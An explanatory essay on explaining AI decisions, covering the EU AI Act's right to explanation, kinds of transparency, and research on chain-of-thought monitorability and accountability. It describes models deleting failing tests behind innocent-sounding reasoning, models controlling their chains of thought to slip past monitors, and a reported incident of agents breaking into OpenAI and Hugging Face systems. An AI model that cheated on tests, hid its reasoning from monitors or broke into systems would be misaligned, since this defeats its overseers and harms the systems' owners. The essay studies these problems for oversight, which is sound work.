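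### The AI Act's right to explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act (2024) gives people a separate right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The right applies only if the decision has legal effects or affects the person to a similar degree, and she considers it harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can demand a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the decision-making procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

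CK's request went to the company that calculated the score, but a request under Article 86 would go to the organisation that used the system, in her case the phone operator. The article also covers decisions that a person makes with a system's help. If a clerk at the operator looks at each score before deciding, an explanation of the system's role should include whether the clerk ever departs from the score, and nobody could find that out by inspecting the scoring system. But Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it might add little for someone in CK's position.

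The Act originally made Article 86 apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. The duties for credit scoring now start on 2 December 2027. The postponed duties are in a different chapter, so Article 86 seems to apply already. But it covers only high-risk systems, and a company could argue that no credit-scoring system counts as high-risk until the classification rules take effect.

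### The algorithm, the code and the run

In 2020 the philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in complex computer systems. Functional transparency is knowledge of the algorithm the whole system follows. Structural transparency is knowledge of how the code carries out that algorithm. Run transparency is knowledge of how the program ran on a particular occasion, with particular hardware and data. Creel was writing about science, where researchers want to find errors and explain their results. She recommended aiming for whichever kind is most useful for the task.

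The imaginary credit score could go wrong in any of these places. The algorithm might penalise people who move often, which an expert could see from the formula. The formula might be fair, but the code might subtract the points for late payments twice. Or both might be fine, but the program might have read a stranger's payment record when the customer applied. Nobody would find that mistake without information about her run.

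CK mainly needed run transparency, since she wanted to know which of her data the company had used and what difference they made. She also needed to know a little about the algorithm, because a record of her own run would not show what would have happened with different data. If the company had sent her only the formula, she would have had functional transparency without knowing which numbers went into it.

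For language models, the code is usually the least informative of the three, since a trained model and an untrained copy with random weights run the same code. Researchers who look for circuits want to know the algorithm the model has learned, although more than one algorithm may fit the same network.

A chain of thought looks like a log, the record a program keeps of its steps as it runs. In the log of an A* maze search, for example, a line appears only if the program has reached the point in its code that writes it. A language model's line "now I'll check her late payments" has no such guarantee, so we would need evidence that it appears because the model is doing what it describes.

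### Whether machines owe us more than people do

A bank manager who turns down a loan may say that the applicant's income is too low, and nobody expects him to explain what happened in his brain. The philosopher John Zerilli and his colleagues worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, possibly because they overestimate how transparent people are.

There is good evidence that people can be wrong about their own reasons. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but none mentioned its position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied that it could have mattered.

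Zerilli and colleagues use Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means explaining something's behavior by the beliefs and goals that would make it reasonable. People justify their actions to one another in these terms. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that we should prefer similar explanations of algorithmic decisions to descriptions of a system's internal architecture.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh disagree, arguing that some situations, including some in automated transport, call for more transparency from algorithms than from people. Suppose a driverless car brakes sharply on an empty road because its software has falsely detected a child. "It thought there was a child" would be a good reason for braking, but the engineers also need to know what caused the false detection. Otherwise, every car with the same software might brake at the same spot. A human driver's mistake would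 be less likely to be repeated in thousands of other cars.

Zerilli and colleagues have the better case on justification. Whether one late payment justifies refusing someone a €10 contract doesn't depend on whether a person or a computer made the decision. Their case is weaker on what caused the decision, because we don't always take people's word for that either. If an employer accused of discrimination says he rejected a woman because she lacked experience, a tribunal can check whether he hired men with even less. Like the juror's, his stated reason could be respectable and still not be the one he acted on.

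So when we ask for evidence about causes, we aren't necessarily asking more of machines than of people. But such evidence is easier to get from a machine, because a company can resubmit the same application a thousand times with one detail changed.

### Predicting behaviour from a chain of thought

Developers who talk about reading a model's reasoning often have another purpose, which is to catch bad behaviour. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. A monitor is often another language model. In OpenAI's example, a model that writes in its chain of thought that it intends to cheat is more monitorable than one that leaves this out.

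*Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper by OpenAI researchers, proposes scoring this by multiplying the share of bad cases the monitor catches by the share of good cases it clears. If a monitor reads texts from 200 runs, catching 90 of the 100 in which a model cheated and clearing 95 of the 100 honest ones, it scores 0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855. A monitor that flagged everything would catch every cheat but score zero, because it would clear no honest runs.

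Even with a high score, most of a monitor's alarms can be false. If the model cheats in only 100 of 10,000 runs, the same monitor will catch 90 cheats and wrongly flag 495 honest runs, so about 85 per cent of its alarms will be false. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that even a monitor with many false alarms can be useful if having the model try again takes few resources.

Some of the tests in *Monitoring Monitorability* come close to testing faithfulness. In the intervention tests, for example, researchers change something about the task and see whether a monitor can tell from the text that the change affected what the model did. Other tests measure only whether the monitor can identify some property of the model's output. The paper concludes that the leading models it tested were generally but not perfectly monitorable, and that reading their chains of thought worked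 better than watching only their actions.

A text can help a monitor predict a model's behaviour without being faithful. Suppose a model writes "time to tidy up the tests" whenever it is about to cheat on a programming task by deleting the tests it can't pass. The sentence is false, but a monitor that has learned that cheating usually follows it can catch every case.

Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, use this separation to improve monitoring. They give a model extra training that rewards chains of thought for having high mutual information with the model's own output, so reading the chain of thought should leave much less uncertainty about what the model will produce. The training improved monitorability in all three models they tested whose chains of thought had become less monitorable. In models that hadn't had this problem, it helped monitors predict unsafe responses.

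But a text could score well on mutual information just by announcing the result. If a model wrote "I'm going to refuse this application" and always did, a monitor could use the text to predict the refusal perfectly, but the text wouldn't reveal the reason. Bakker and Anwar also report that the chain of thought became more relevant to the final answer, which suggests that the training did more than produce announcements. Still, a chain of thought can be relevant to an answer without correctly describing what led to it.

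A faithful text can also be hard to monitor, for instance because nobody can read it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) therefore scores texts on whether a person can follow them (legibility) and whether they contain all the reasoning the model needed for its output (coverage). The paper distinguishes these properties from faithfulness. Because the scores depend on what a human reader can follow, a more capable monitor might still be able to use a low-scoring text.

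### Why newer models may be harder to monitor

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), OpenAI's Pachocki and colleagues examined how the stages of a model's development affect monitorability. They measured it indirectly, by how well a model reasons without a chain of thought and how well it can control what its chain of thought looks like.

Silent reasoning matters because it leaves less for a monitor to read. If a model could follow ten swaps of the cups in a single forward pass, the ball's nine intermediate positions might never appear in its text.

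Pachocki and colleagues found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their base model has lower perplexity. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If $p_1, \dots, p_n$ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next,

$\text{perplexity} = (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_n)^{-1/n}$

A model that gave two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.125 has a perplexity of 4 on them, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. Developers try to lower perplexity because this generally makes models more capable. Some architectural changes also improved a model's silent reasoning.

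Reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results, can increase the model's control over its chain of thought, and so can training on text that other models generated. In March 2026, OpenAI described several leading models' poor control over their chains of thought as good news, and reported that control fell quickly as models received more training after the initial stage. The November results are less reassuring. Some recent models can alter what their chains of thought show, as Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports of GPT-6 Astra.

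Pachocki and colleagues conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as developers make them more intelligent. They also call their two signs imperfect. A model that could work without writing out its steps may still write them all down, and one that can control its text may not tend to use that ability to mislead anyone. The business magazine Inc. Russia reports that in some of the tests, models with more control over their text were no better at getting past monitors.

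The decline may also have a commercial reason. Inc. Russia mentions earlier OpenAI research in which a smaller model with a long chain of thought sometimes matched a larger one with a short chain. The smaller model was easier to monitor but needed more computing power to reach the same result. A company that answers millions of requests might not want to pay for the extra computing.

### Accountability after an incident

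In *Suspicious Minds*, the lawyers O'Keefe and Winter (2026) argue that AI systems nobody can monitor undermine accountability, and that developers shouldn't make systems more capable in ways that make them harder to scrutinise. They begin with an incident in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents spent several days breaking into the computer systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Reports of similar incidents followed, including some involving models from Anthropic and Google.

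Investigators of such an incident can usually tell from records of an agent's actions that it entered a system without permission, but the records may not show whether it misunderstood its instructions or recognised the limit and ignored it. The law often treats that difference as crucial when the intruder is human. An AI agent can't stand trial, but the difference could still affect what its developer should have noticed and prevented. METR tried to answer a question of this kind in its report on the Hugging Face attack, and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the evaluation they were taking would score them.

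Chains of thought could be useful here much as emails are in a fraud case. Employees sometimes lie in emails, and they leave things out. But investigators can compare what employees wrote at the time with what they did, and this is usually better evidence than a statement the company prepares afterwards.

Courts can hold a company responsible without knowing why its system misbehaved. If the brakes on a new car fail, the manufacturer may have to pay even if nobody can explain the failure. A legislature could apply a similar rule to AI agents, which would make it easier to decide who pays. But a regulator would still have trouble judging whether the developer's repairs would prevent another attack.

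Prediction and accountability also need different evidence. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever an agent is about to leave its sandbox could prevent another attack, even if it relied on a phrase unrelated to the agent's reasons. To explain the last attack, investigators would need to know what led the agents to do it.

### Evidence for each claim

Suppose a bank's language model rejects a loan application after writing, "She missed two payments last year, so lending to her is too risky." The bank might claim that the refusal was justified, that the missed payments led the model to refuse, or that its monitors can tell from texts like this when the model is about to treat someone unfairly.

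To show that the refusal was justified, the bank would need evidence that the applicant missed two payments, that people with similar records often fail to repay, and that the law allows it to refuse such applicants. It wouldn't need to know anything about the model's activations. Even a complete account of the circuit that led from the missed payments to the refusal wouldn't be evidence that missed payments are a good reason to refuse a loan.

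To find out whether the missed payments caused the refusal, the bank could remove them from the application and submit it again. Since the model samples its tokens partly at random, the bank should submit both versions many times. If the model turned down 95 of 100 copies of the original but only 10 of 100 copies without the missed payments, the missed payments clearly made a difference. If it turned down 95 of each, something else, perhaps the applicant's postcode, was enough to produce the refusal. The missed payments might have been enough too, so the bank should also test copies with only the postcode changed, and copies with the postcode changed and the missed payments removed.

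These tests can show which data mattered, but not whether the model used the sentence it wrote. To test that, the bank would have to change the sentence but not the application, and see whether the decision changed. To establish that the model took an unwritten intermediate step, researchers would have to intervene on its activations. Neither a sensible-sounding sentence nor the fact that an experienced loan officer would have made the same decision is evidence of what caused the model's decision.

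To test the claim about monitoring, the bank would first need to identify unfair decisions without relying on the texts. For example, it could submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and look for pairs that got different results. It could then measure how many of the unfair decisions the monitor catches and how many fair ones it wrongly flags. It would have to include kinds of loan the monitor hadn't seen before, and repeat the test whenever it changed the model. A few texts that openly mention the applicant's sex wouldn't be enough, because the bank still wouldn't know how many unfair decisions came with innocent-looking texts. METR expects simple biases to leave little trace in a chain of thought, so there might be many such decisions.
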